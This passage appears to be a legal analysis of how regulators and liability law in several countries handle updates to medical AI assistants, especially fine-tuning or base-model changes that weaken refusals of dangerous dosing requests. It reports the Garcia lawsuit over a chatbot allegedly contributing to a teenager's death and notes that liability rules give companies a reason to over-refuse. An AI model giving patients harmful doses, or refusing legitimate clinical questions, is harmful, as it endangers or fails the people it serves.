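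The manufacturer is responsible for all this, even if it did not build the model. British device law does not mention generative models. The EU requires developers of base models to give documentation to companies that build on them, but the UK has no equivalent rule, so the manufacturer must rely on whatever contract it can negotiate.

### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA launched the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. The Commission published its final report on 10 September 2026. According to MLex (2026), it recommended a staged rollout for new AI tools, continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA and easy public access to information about devices, including incidents. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares the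 first stage to the plates that learner drivers display on their cars.

The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, but acceptance does not change the law (UK government, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Amendments to the Health Bill would support a future licensing regime for devices (Healthcare Today, *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled*, 2026). The next phase of the Airlock will focus on monitoring devices and managing them safely throughout their life (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026).

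A staged rollout would limit how many patients a bad update could reach, but it would be a poor way to detect weakened refusals. At the rates assumed earlier for the medicines assistant, a first stage of 5,000 conversations would contain five dangerous dosing requests, and the assistant would have about a 60% chance of answering none of them, so the company would still need a separate refusal test. For change B, the value of staging also depends on whether the rollout restarts from the first stage when the base model changes. If it does not, every patient could receive the new model at once.

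### Japan's advance confirmation of improvements

Under Japan's Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Act, a company that wants to change an approved device normally has to apply for approval of a "partial change". It can make minor changes that do not affect quality, effectiveness or safety without approval, but must notify the authorities within 30 days.

Japan added a third route, IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), in September 2020, more than two years before Congress gave PCCPs a legal basis. Suppose a company sells software that finds 90% of polyps during a colonoscopy, and the company expects to raise that rate once it has more images.

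1. The company writes a change plan. It will retrain the model on new images, and the new version must find at least 93% of polyps on a specified test without raising more false alarms.
2. The company applies for confirmation of the plan. The Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA), which reviews devices for the health ministry, examines whether the change and the tests are sound.
3. Once it has confirmation, the company collects the images, retrains the model and runs the tests.
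4. If the new version finds 94%, the company notifies the authorities a set number of days before making the change. It does not need a second approval.
5. If the change does not follow the plan, the ministry can order the company to stop.

If the new version found only 91% of polyps, the company would miss its target and need ordinary approval to release that version. Changing the plan itself requires a new confirmation.

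IDATEN differs from an American PCCP mainly in the fourth step. A US manufacturer with an authorised plan can release a conforming update without telling the FDA first, while a Japanese manufacturer must notify the authorities beforehand. This gives the authorities a chance to intervene, although they would check the update only against the plan.

The provisions do not name generative models or any other kind of AI. The company that holds the approval is responsible for the whole device, including a base model it did not make.

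Without a confirmed plan, change A would need approval as a partial change, because it affects both performance and safety. With a plan that set only an accuracy target, the company could probably notify the authorities and release the version with weaker refusals. Change B is less clear. A plan has to describe the improvement, which is difficult if the next base model does not exist yet, so a partial-change application seems more likely. In the hosted variant, the company cannot give the advance notice that the scheme requires, because it discovers the change only afterwards.

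English translations of the Act are unofficial, and only the Japanese text has legal force.

### South Korea's guideline for generative devices

South Korea moved software and AI medical devices into a separate law, the Digital Medical Products Act, which took effect on 24 January 2025. On the same day, the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS) issued a guideline on approving medical devices that use generative AI. The guideline gives examples of such devices and explains how to complete an application, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2025).

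The Act requires manufacturers and importers to obtain permits, according to Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2025* (2025). AI that supports clinical decisions typically counts as a digital medical device and needs approval from MFDS. A Korean company that imported the medicines assistant would therefore be responsible to MFDS for a product built on a third company's base model, and that third company might have no dealings with MFDS.

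The applicant chose the tuning data, so it can say where the dialogues came from and who checked the answers. It can also test the finished assistant for unsafe outputs. But it can describe only what the base developer has disclosed about the base model's training, including how the developer taught the model to refuse requests, so that part of the application could be thin. A guideline on how to apply cannot fix this, because it does not oblige the base developer to disclose anything.

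MFDS had already explained its general approach in slides published by IMDRF (2024). It said that some products, such as generative devices, are difficult to evaluate in themselves, and that it planned to focus on the company's responsibility and its system for managing products. This makes sense for models that change often, because a company that reruns its safety tests after every update would catch weakened refusals that a single review before sale could not. The approach fails if the company's procedures don't cover refusals, since the ministry would be relying on those procedures.

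The same slides proposed simpler procedures for changes to AI devices, including PCCPs. The ministry's English summary is unclear about how far the new law goes. MFDS (2025) writes that "major changes are required to make post-market changes as predetermined", which may mean that major changes need approval and that a company can settle some of them in advance. MFDS cautions in a note on an English version of its older device rules that the translation is not binding.

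Change B would presumably be a major change. It is unclear whether MFDS would also consider change A major, since it lowers the refusal rate but improves accuracy and keeps the same intended use. The rules are also still changing. Dailypharm (2026) reports that MFDS revised its approval regulation to clarify when digital devices need clinical trial data and to let more companies with certified quality systems qualify for special treatment.

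### China's split between algorithm and data

China's National Medical Products Administration set out its approach to updates in two March 2022 guidelines, one on medical software and one on AI devices. The English versions in circulation are unofficial. Major software updates need a change registration, so the regulator reviews them before release. Manufacturers can make minor updates under their own quality systems and include the details in their next change registration.

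The regulator distinguishes two kinds of AI update. An algorithm-driven update changes the algorithm itself, for example its structure, its workflow or the type of data it takes in, and is normally major. A data-driven update only adds training data, and is major if the test results show a statistically significant difference from those of the last registered version. Replacing all the old training data and retraining counts as an algorithm-driven update.

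| Update to the medicines assistant | Kind | Change registration |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a new base model (change B) | Algorithm-driven | Normally needed |
| Replace all the earlier dialogues with new ones and retrain | Algorithm-driven | Normally needed |
| Add dialogues, and test results change significantly | Data-driven | Needed |
| Add dialogues, and test results do not change significantly | Data-driven | Not needed |

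This is the clearest of the four systems and in one respect the strictest, because a significant improvement triggers review just as a decline does. If Change A raised accuracy significantly, it would need a change registration even if nobody had tested refusals, so a reviewer would at least see the new version.

The weakness is that statistical significance depends on the size of the test set. Suppose accuracy rises from 82% to 86%. If each version answers 200 questions, treated as independent samples, the difference is about 1.1 standard errors and the update is minor. With 2,000 questions, it is about 3.5 standard errors and the update is major. A company that tests more thoroughly is therefore more likely to face a review, which gives it a reason to test less. The regulator could remove that incentive by fixing the size of the test set or by setting a margin, as IMVARIA's plan did for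 Fibresolve.

The two categories also fit fine-tuned models awkwardly. In change A, the company continues training an existing model on new dialogues alone. It has arguably only added data, since the weights still reflect the old dialogues, but it has also trained the model on an entirely new data set. The guideline was written with models trained for a single task in mind, and it does not make clear which category applies.

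The 2022 guideline on AI devices does not mention large language models and has no equivalent of a PCCP. It covers transfer learning, in which a developer starts from an already trained model, and calls for summary information from the applicant on that model's data and testing. The applicant is responsible for the device, so a company that built on a downloaded model would have to get this information from whatever the base developer has published.

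These rules apply only if the assistant is a medical device, which is doubtful in China. Under classification guidance from 2021, AI software is a device if its core function is to process data from medical devices for a medical purpose, but not if it works from other information, such as a patient's own account of symptoms. An assistant that analysed glucose meter readings could qualify, but one that answered typed questions about tablets might not, in which case neither change would need registration.

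A fine-tuned medical model offered to the public in China would probably come under the country's rules for generative AI services, which set a refusal rate. Under TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, providers must keep two banks of test questions, one that the model should refuse and one that it should not. On a random sample of at least 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second. A provider that builds on another company's base model must use one that is on file with the authorities.

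The two limits cover both refusal and over-refusal, as a medical test should, but the questions that a model must refuse concern political content and discrimination. A company could therefore meet the standard with a model that tells patients how to take a fatal dose. If the same test covered dosing requests, the assistant would start with a refusal rate right at the minimum. With 300 questions, it would pass only slightly more than half the time. After change A, when its refusal rate is 90%, it would almost always fail.

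## Who pays for harm under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive

Refusal tests and device rules are meant to stop a dangerous answer before it reaches a patient. If one gets through, liability law decides who pays. In the EU that law is about to change, because the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability directive from 1985. The new directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed in May.)

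Liability under the directive is strict, so an injured patient does not have to show that anyone was careless. The patient can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. National law cannot cap the total compensation. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital could not use the directive to recover its own losses.

### Software as a product and a base model as a component

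The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive lists software as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. This applies to all commercial software, so the maker of a chatbot that falls outside medical device law can still be liable for harm the chatbot causes.

The directive does not mention general-purpose models. However, it defines a component as "any item, whether tangible or intangible" that is part of a product or connected to it, which seems to cover downloaded model weights. A hosted model would probably count as a "related service", meaning a digital service that the product needs to work, which the directive also treats as a component.

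The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product and gives e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. A base developer might therefore argue that weights are only information, and the medical company might argue that a wrong dose on a screen is no different from a wrong dose in a book. Neither argument looks strong, because weights determine what the software does and, according to the preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution". Courts have yet to rule on either point.

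### What makes an assistant defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that "a person is entitled to expect". This depends on what the public at large may expect, given the intended users and any foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable. People do misread medicine labels, so the company could not easily dismiss a confused question as misuse. An otherwise defective assistant would still be defective if it warned users to consult a doctor.

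The directive does not set an acceptable failure rate. After change A, the second round of fine-tuning, the medicines assistant refuses 90% of dangerous dosing requests. The company could argue that no model refuses every such request. The patient could reply that the public expects an assistant sold for this purpose not to recommend an overdose, however well it performs on average. The patient's position seems stronger, at least for a plain request that a competent pharmacist would have recognised as dangerous. In MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, Andrew Tettenborn, a professor in Swansea, is less hopeful for claimants. He asks how much safety people may expect from a program that learns by itself, given that defects are already hard to prove in ordinary products. The medicines assistant is a slightly easier case because its weights stay fixed between releases.

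The patient cannot prove the assistant defective just by showing that an earlier version refused the request. Under the directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists, even if the better one came first. The earlier version would still be useful evidence that the company could have built a safer assistant.

One successful claim could make later ones easier. A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. This could apply to a software release, since every copy has the same weights. The company would argue that the earlier finding doesn't settle the later claim, because the second patient asked a different question.

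Over-refusal is much less likely to lead to a claim, because the test concerns safety and not fitness for use. An assistant that won't answer a nurse's question about morphine is less useful, but usually not defective. An assistant that refuses to tell someone in an emergency to seek help might be defective. The directive therefore gives companies a reason to make their products refuse too much.

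### What the patient has to prove

Suppose a patient taking morphine at home misreads the label, takes a double dose and asks a company's fine-tuned assistant how much more to take for the pain. The base model would have refused to give a number, but the assistant gives one, and the patient suffers lasting injury.

The patient must prove that the assistant was defective, that they were injured and that the defect caused the injury. The company holds much of the evidence. Once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. That could include the record of the conversation, the training data and the refusal tests on each version. The company may also have to compile existing evidence into a new document, but the directive does not clearly oblige it to carry out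 new tests.

The directive places the duty to disclose evidence on the defendant and leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A patient who wants to see the base developer's safety tests therefore has a reason to sue that developer as well as the one that fine-tuned the model.

A court must presume that the assistant was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence as the court ordered.
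- The patient shows that the assistant broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of harm.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm in foreseeable use. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

The second presumption makes device law relevant to the claim. If the company never considered dangerous questions from confused patients, the patient could argue that the company broke the Medical Device Regulation's rule on controlling foreseeable misuse.

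The presumption that may matter most for AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The patient then only has to show that the assistant was likely to be defective, or that the defect was a likely cause of the injury, and does not have to explain how the model works. The European Union cites innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of such complexity. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

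Businesses worry about how courts will apply the new rules. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumption for difficult cases easier to obtain. Countries generally may not depart from the directive's level of protection, however.

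If the base model is open-weight, the patient's expert can also run it. Suppose the expert replays the conversation 100 times on each model, and the base model refuses 98 times while the assistant gives a dangerous dose 70 times. This is much better evidence about the cause than the average refusal rates. If the average refusal rate fell from 95% to 90%, the base model would have refused at least half of the dangerous requests that the assistant answers, but this patient's request may not be among them.

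### When the company's fine-tuning removed the refusal

The claim against the company is fairly simple once the patient has proved the defect. The company is liable as the maker of the finished product, and also for any defective component it chose to build in. It cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared in an update released long after the sale, because it controlled the update.

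The base developer is liable only if the base model was defective and made the assistant defective. That is hard to show when the base model refused the same request that led to the injury. The patient's best argument is that the base model's refusals were too easily lost in fine-tuning. Developers publish open-weight models for others to fine-tune, so fine-tuning is a foreseeable use, and users might expect refusals to survive training on ordinary medical dialogues.

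This argument has some force if the developer advertised the model for medical fine-tuning and gave no warning, but it is weaker as a general rule. Cao and colleagues found that some models keep their refusals better than others under identical training, but the existence of a better model does not by itself make the others defective. The base developer can also reply that the company chose the data and the amount of training, and was able to test the result.

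The main defences would work out differently for the two developers:

| Defence | The company | The base developer |
|---|---|---|
| The defect arose after the product went on the market | Fails, because the company controls its updates | Probably works for downloaded weights |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time | Weak, because research on lost refusals dates from 2023 | Weak for the same reason |
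| The component became a problem because of the finished product's design | Not available | Strong, if fine-tuning counts as design |

A component maker can use the third defence when the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. Fine-tuning should normally count as design because it determines how the assistant behaves. The base model's developer would have a weaker defence if it had recommended the fine-tuning method.

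The first defence fails if a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control caused the defect, and "control" includes authorising or consenting to someone else's modification. An open-weight licence expressly permits modification, so a literal reading could leave the base developer without this defence whenever someone fine-tunes its model.

That reading probably goes too far. The preamble's example of consent is an appliance maker that agrees to a third party's updates, which is much more specific than a licence granted to everyone. Under the preamble, making it technically possible to add a component does not amount to consent. Even if a court adopted the literal reading, the base developer could rely on the defence about the finished product's design. Its position would be worse if it ran the fine-tuning on its own servers, because it would then have made the modification itself.

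### When a hospital fine-tunes the assistant

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. The company can be liable without this rule, but a hospital that fine-tuned the company's assistant might be liable only because of it.

Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product safety law, including the AI Act's separate test where it applies. If safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial under the directive if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

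The hospital's fine-tuning could meet both conditions if it weakened the model's refusals, even with a small training run. A test based on the amount of training might miss this. For example, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that Hacker and Holweg's 2025 proposal would treat fine-tuning with minor adjustments as insubstantial.

The hospital can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This defence is easier to apply to a repaired machine than to a neural network, in which every request passes through the altered weights. The hospital's best evidence would be that the company's original version gave the same dangerous answer.

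A public hospital would probably not be exempt from the directive just because it charges nothing. The preamble treats products made for a publicly funded service as economic in character, and the directive counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer. A hospital that relies on the in-house exemption in device law may therefore still have to compensate a patient harmed by its model.

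### How the developers share the cost

If both developers are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either. Suppose the damages are €400,000 and national law makes the company responsible for three quarters. The patient could collect the full €400,000 from the base developer, which could then claim €300,000 from the company. If the company were bankrupt, the base developer would bear the whole amount.

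*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes instead that each participant be responsible for the layers of an AI system that it controls. This is a sensible way to divide the cost between businesses, but it would be a poor rule for injured patients, who would first have to find out which layer had failed. The directive avoids this problem by making the company responsible for the whole assistant and letting businesses divide the cost later.

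The directive does not forbid contracts that move the cost of compensation from one business to another. Under the indemnity in Google's licence for MedGemma, a medical company could end up paying Google's share as well as its own, unless national contract law prevents it. However, a developer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the patient, so supplying a model "as is" does not defeat the patient's claim.

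The directive lets a manufacturer agree not to pursue a software supplier that was a micro or small enterprise when it put its component on the market. This rule could protect a start-up that sells a safety filter. It would not cover a large base developer, and national law would decide whether a similar waiver in that developer's favour was valid.

### When the base developer's update removed the refusal

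In the hosted variant, the company changes nothing, and the assistant stops refusing because the base developer updated the model. The patient has a good claim against the base developer, which cannot argue that the defect arose after the model left its control. The developer also cannot easily blame the assistant's design, which was the same before the update. It might argue that the company should have added a filter, but before the update the assistant was safer even without one.

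The company is still liable too. It chose to build the assistant on a hosted model and, under most contracts, agreed to receive updates. In the European Union's example, a television maker advertises its television with a video app that the buyer has to download from another firm. If the app is defective, the television maker is liable alongside the app's maker, even if the defect appears after the sale.

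The company would have a stronger argument that it never consented to the update if its contract fixed the model version and the base developer changed it anyway. A court might still hold the company liable, because it had consented to integrating the service and could update its own product. The contract would be most useful when the company later tried to recover the damages from the base developer. Records of nightly refusal tests would also help, since they could show when the model's behaviour changed.

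Keeping an old model can also expose a manufacturer to liability. The directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer cannot use the later-defect defence if the product is defective because it lacks an update that was needed to maintain safety and was within the manufacturer's control. The preamble discusses this rule mainly in relation to cybersecurity, so it is unclear whether a court would apply it when the missing update is a newer base model with better refusals.

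### Is a release of open weights a commercial activity?

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a medical company builds such software into its product, the company is liable for defects in the software and the original developer is not. Whether a patient harmed by a fine-tuned model can also sue the base model's developer therefore depends on whether the base model falls under this exemption.

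On a narrow reading of "commercial activity", the directive does not cover a company that posts model weights on a public repository and takes neither money nor personal data. The preamble supports this reading, stating that publishing free software on an open repository does not normally count as making it available on the market. Its two examples of commercial supply are charging a price and collecting personal data for most purposes other than improving the software. A broader reading that treated every release by a business as commercial would give companies a strong reason to stop sharing their models.

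On a broad reading, a business can supply a product commercially without charging for it. The directive covers products supplied "free of charge" in the course of a commercial activity, and the preamble mentions sponsoring campaigns. A company may release a model's weights for free to earn money elsewhere, by attracting customers to its cloud service or getting other firms to build products around its technology.

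The broad reading is more convincing when the release clearly supports a paid service, but a court could reasonably prefer the narrow reading for a research model that the company does not use to sell anything. A university that publishes a model for research would usually fall outside the directive under either.

Some open-weight models may not qualify for the exclusion because they may not be free and open-source software. The preamble describes such software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Google's restrictions on MedGemma and Meta's special condition for very large companies do not fit that description well. It is also debatable whether weights without the training code and data count as open source. Even outside the exclusion, a developer can be liable only if it put the model on the market commercially.

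An exemption from one EU law does not necessarily apply under another. inno3's *Open Source and AI* notes that the AI Act's exemption depends on a free licence and publication, while the Product Liability Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act use different criteria. A base developer could therefore be exempt from the AI Act's duty to document its model for medical companies but still have to compensate those companies' patients for harm.

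### Older products and late national laws

The 1985 directive still applies to products placed on the market before 9 December 2026. People who claim under it cannot rely on the new rules on disclosure and presumptions, and it is unclear whether that directive treats software as a product.

A substantial update can move a product from the old rules to the new ones, because the directive treats the modified product as new from that point. If the company launched the assistant in 2025 and moved it to a new base model in 2027, the new rules would probably apply. The ten-year limit on claims would also start again. Change A would have the same effect only if it counted as substantial.

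It is less clear whether the new directive covers an older base model. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, but a company could build a new assistant on it in 2027. A patient harmed by the assistant would argue that the directive governs the whole claim because the assistant is new. Meta could reply that its own product was on the market years earlier.

EU countries have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws and the other twelve had published none. Germany's parliament then scheduled a vote on its law for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed it that month (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, consultation on a draft ended on 12 November,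 but the government had not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

Delay in writing the directive into national law matters because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies. Courts in countries that are late must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law. A patient who loses a claim because of the delay might be able to seek compensation from the state, but that would require a second and probably slower case.

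Even countries that write the directive into national law on time will not have identical rules. Finland will keep excluding the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany generally allows it. The difference may be small when fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals of harmful requests, because researchers have already documented that problem, but it could matter for a failure nobody has yet thought to test for.

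### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive leaves to fault law

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for fault-based claims, in which the injured person has to show that someone was careless. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wanted the law to go further by imposing strict liability for general-purpose AI systems and covering open-source systems, whether commercial or not (Fernandez, 2023, *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*).

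The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). National fault law therefore still governs claims that the Product Liability Directive does not cover. These include claims against a doctor who relied carelessly on the assistant, claims by a hospital for its own financial losses, and claims by a patient against the developer of non-commercial free software.

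The last of these could matter for medical models that researchers publish without selling. The patient would have to prove that the researchers failed to take reasonable care, without the presumptions that the withdrawn proposal would have provided. A prominent warning that the model was unsafe for patients would help the researchers' defence. The patient would have a stronger case if the researchers had invited developers to use the model in patient care without testing its refusals, but might still struggle to recover much from a small research group.

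## Garcia v. Character Technologies and the liability of base developers in the United States

The new EU directive covers software and its components in one law. The United States has no federal equivalent, so an injured patient would mostly rely on state law, much of which judges developed in cases about physical goods. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida considered whether the alleged supplier of a chatbot's underlying model could be liable under that law. The case involved a companion chatbot and a teenager's death, not a medical device.

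### What the lawsuit alleged against Google

Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida set out her allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), its ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss.

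The founders of Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google" and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. From May 2023, Google also supplied chips and cloud services, and she alleged that the product would not have existed without them. Google replied that it had supplied no component part of the app and had not substantially participated in integrating one into it.

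The court applied a rule from section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law by a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The Restatement is not binding, but many courts follow it. Under section 5, a component's supplier is liable for harm caused by the finished product in either of two situations:

- The component was itself defective, and that defect caused the harm.
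- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Garcia's claim survived on the second ground. The court first reasoned that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia had alleged that Google contributed directly, and the court accepted the chips and cloud services as support for her claim that Google had substantially participated. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which could lead a child to believe that the characters were real.

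The court was generous to Garcia in its reasoning on participation. It cited an earlier case in which a supplier had designed car seats with the carmaker, yet had not substantially participated in integrating them into the car. Providing computing power seems further removed from a product's design than that. The app also needed electricity to run, but that does not mean the power company helped to design it.

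The court also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance with it. Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its models, and on services that Google had adapted to Character Technologies' needs. A base developer's general awareness that fine-tuning can weaken refusals would probably not be actual knowledge that a particular medical product was defective. The developer would face a greater risk of liability if it had tested a customer's assistant, seen it recommend overdoses and continued to host it.

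### How little the ruling decided

At this stage, a US court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim. Nobody had yet proved that any code or weights from Google were in the app. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson denied that the company had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". The order does not bind other courts.

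The court left partly open whether an app's output can be treated as a product, which would matter to the maker of a medicines assistant. It treated Character.AI as a product only to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's examples of design defects included the lack of age checks and users' inability to exclude indecent content. A medicines assistant's failure to refuse a dangerous request resembles the inability to exclude content. The assistant's maker could reply that a dangerous dose is information, which courts generally do not treat as a product.

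The defendants also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. At that stage, the court was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech, so another defendant could raise the argument.

Garcia never reached trial. A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that the plaintiff had agreed to settle with all the remaining defendants, including Google, as Duffy reported for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms were not immediately available, according to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* explains that the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The component claim therefore ended without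 any finding on what Google had supplied.

Some prominent later lawsuits do not raise the same question. In August 2025, for example, the parents of another teenager sued OpenAI, which had built both the model and the chatbot.

### Applying the component rule to the medicines assistant

Suppose the injured patient in the EU example, who asked a question about morphine that the base model would have refused to answer, sues in an American court instead. The company is the obvious defendant because it designed and sold the assistant. Whether the patient can also recover damages from the base developer depends on how the company obtained and adapted the model.

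| How the company got its model | Was the base model itself defective? | Did the base developer substantially participate in the integration? |
|---|---|---|
| It downloaded open weights and fine-tuned them | Hard to prove, because the base model refused the request | No |
| It used the base developer's standard fine-tuning service with its own data | Hard to prove, for the same reason | Doubtful, though the Garcia order would help the patient |
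| The base developer's engineers helped to design the assistant and its training | Hard to prove, for the same reason | Probably |
| It used a hosted model, and an update removed the refusal | Much easier to prove | The patient may not need to prove this |

A base developer that publishes weights with general instructions does not thereby participate in designing a particular company's assistant. Under the Restatement's commentary, technical advice about a component does not by itself count as substantial participation. The developer's engineers would go beyond advice if they selected the training dialogues or decided which dosing questions the assistant should answer.

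The standard fine-tuning service is the hardest case. The base developer runs the training and holds the resulting weights, so it is more involved than Google would have been if it had only provided computing power. But the company supplies the data, decides what the product is for and may be one of thousands of customers using the same automated service. If courts treated the base developer's role as substantial participation, they would make base developers responsible for products they had never seen.

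### Is a base model defective if its refusals are easy to remove?

The patient's best argument on the first ground is that the base model was defective from the start because ordinary fine-tuning could remove its refusals. In many states, a plaintiff who alleges a design defect has to show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk.

There is some evidence for such an alternative, since the Qwen model that Cao and colleagues tested kept its refusals better than the Llama model did under identical training. A base developer is also well placed to make refusals durable, because one improvement to a base model could protect patients across all the medical versions built on it.

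However, the evidence does not show what the Llama model's developer should have done differently. The Qwen model was larger, and nobody has established why its refusals lasted better. The derivative developer would apply RefusalGuard, the method that preserved most refusals in a Llama model, during fine-tuning. Its results suggest the medical company could have prevented the loss, which helps the base developer's defence.

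Medical companies also have good reason to change a model's refusals, since they need to keep it from refusing legitimate requests. If no customer could alter the refusals, the model would be harder to misuse but less useful in a hospital. The base developer could reasonably argue that adjustable refusals help make its model a good component.

On present evidence, the design claim looks weak unless a safer method was available at little cost. A failure-to-warn claim may be stronger because the risk is well documented and a base developer could easily tell customers to retest refusals after fine-tuning. Google's advice to developers who adapt MedGemma does not include this step.

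Even so, under the Restatement's commentary, a component supplier generally has no duty to warn a sophisticated buyer that the component is unsuitable for the buyer's special purpose. The patient would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference, which is difficult if the company already knew the risk. The claim would be strongest if the base developer had wrongly told customers that the model's safeguards would survive fine-tuning.

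### When federal device law blocks a claim

If the assistant is a medical device, federal law may block some state claims. The device statute does not allow states to impose safety requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them. The Supreme Court has interpreted this rule differently for the two main routes to market.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) was about a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The FDA had authorised the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding route. The court held that this approval imposed federal requirements specific to the catheter. A jury finding that the design was unsafe would in effect have added a state requirement, so the patient could not pursue his main claims.

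Devices cleared through the 510(k) route get much less protection from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman sued over a failed pacemaker lead. The Supreme Court allowed her claims because the FDA's clearance showed that the device was equivalent to one already on the market, not that it was safe. The court noted that the FDA spent 1,200 hours reviewing an application for premarket approval but an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) submission.

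The FDA cleared UpDoc and most other AI devices through the 510(k) route. A company that sold the medicines assistant with 510(k) clearance would therefore usually have to defend a claim about weakened refusals on its merits. The law is less settled for De Novo devices such as Fibresolve, because the FDA sets special controls for each new type of device, and a manufacturer could argue that these are specific enough to displace state law.

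Under premarket approval, a gap in the change control plan could let a dangerous version of the assistant reach the patient and also prevent compensation afterwards. Suppose the FDA approved the assistant with a plan that set an accuracy target but no refusal criterion, and the company then carried out change A, its second round of fine-tuning, exactly as planned. The patient would struggle to find a claim that *Riegel* does not bar, because the company met the federal requirements. If the company had departed from the plan, the patient could still sue under a state duty that matched the federal one.

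### Doctors, hospitals and the duty to warn

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, makers of prescription drugs and devices can often satisfy their duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. The doctrine assumes that the doctor knows the patient and can judge which risks matter.

That assumption partly fits UpDoc, because a clinician prescribes it and sets the dosing limits. But the clinician is not present if the software misses a symptom the patient mentions. The doctrine fits the medicines assistant even less well, particularly if patients can use it without a prescription. According to the Restatement, manufacturers should warn patients directly when they have reason to know that health professionals will not be in a position to reduce the risk. The doctrine also applies only to warnings, so it is not a defense to a claim that the assistant's design was unsafe.

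Doctors remain responsible for their own negligence. A doctor who prescribes a dose suggested by an AI assistant, without a check that a careful colleague would have made, could face a malpractice claim even if the software was also defective. Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' negligence and, in many states, for carelessly choosing or supervising the equipment they use. Strict product liability seldom applies to them, because courts usually treat hospitals as providing a service, not selling devices. A hospital that fine-tuned its own assistant would have a weaker argument against strict liability, because it would have done part of the manufacturer's work.

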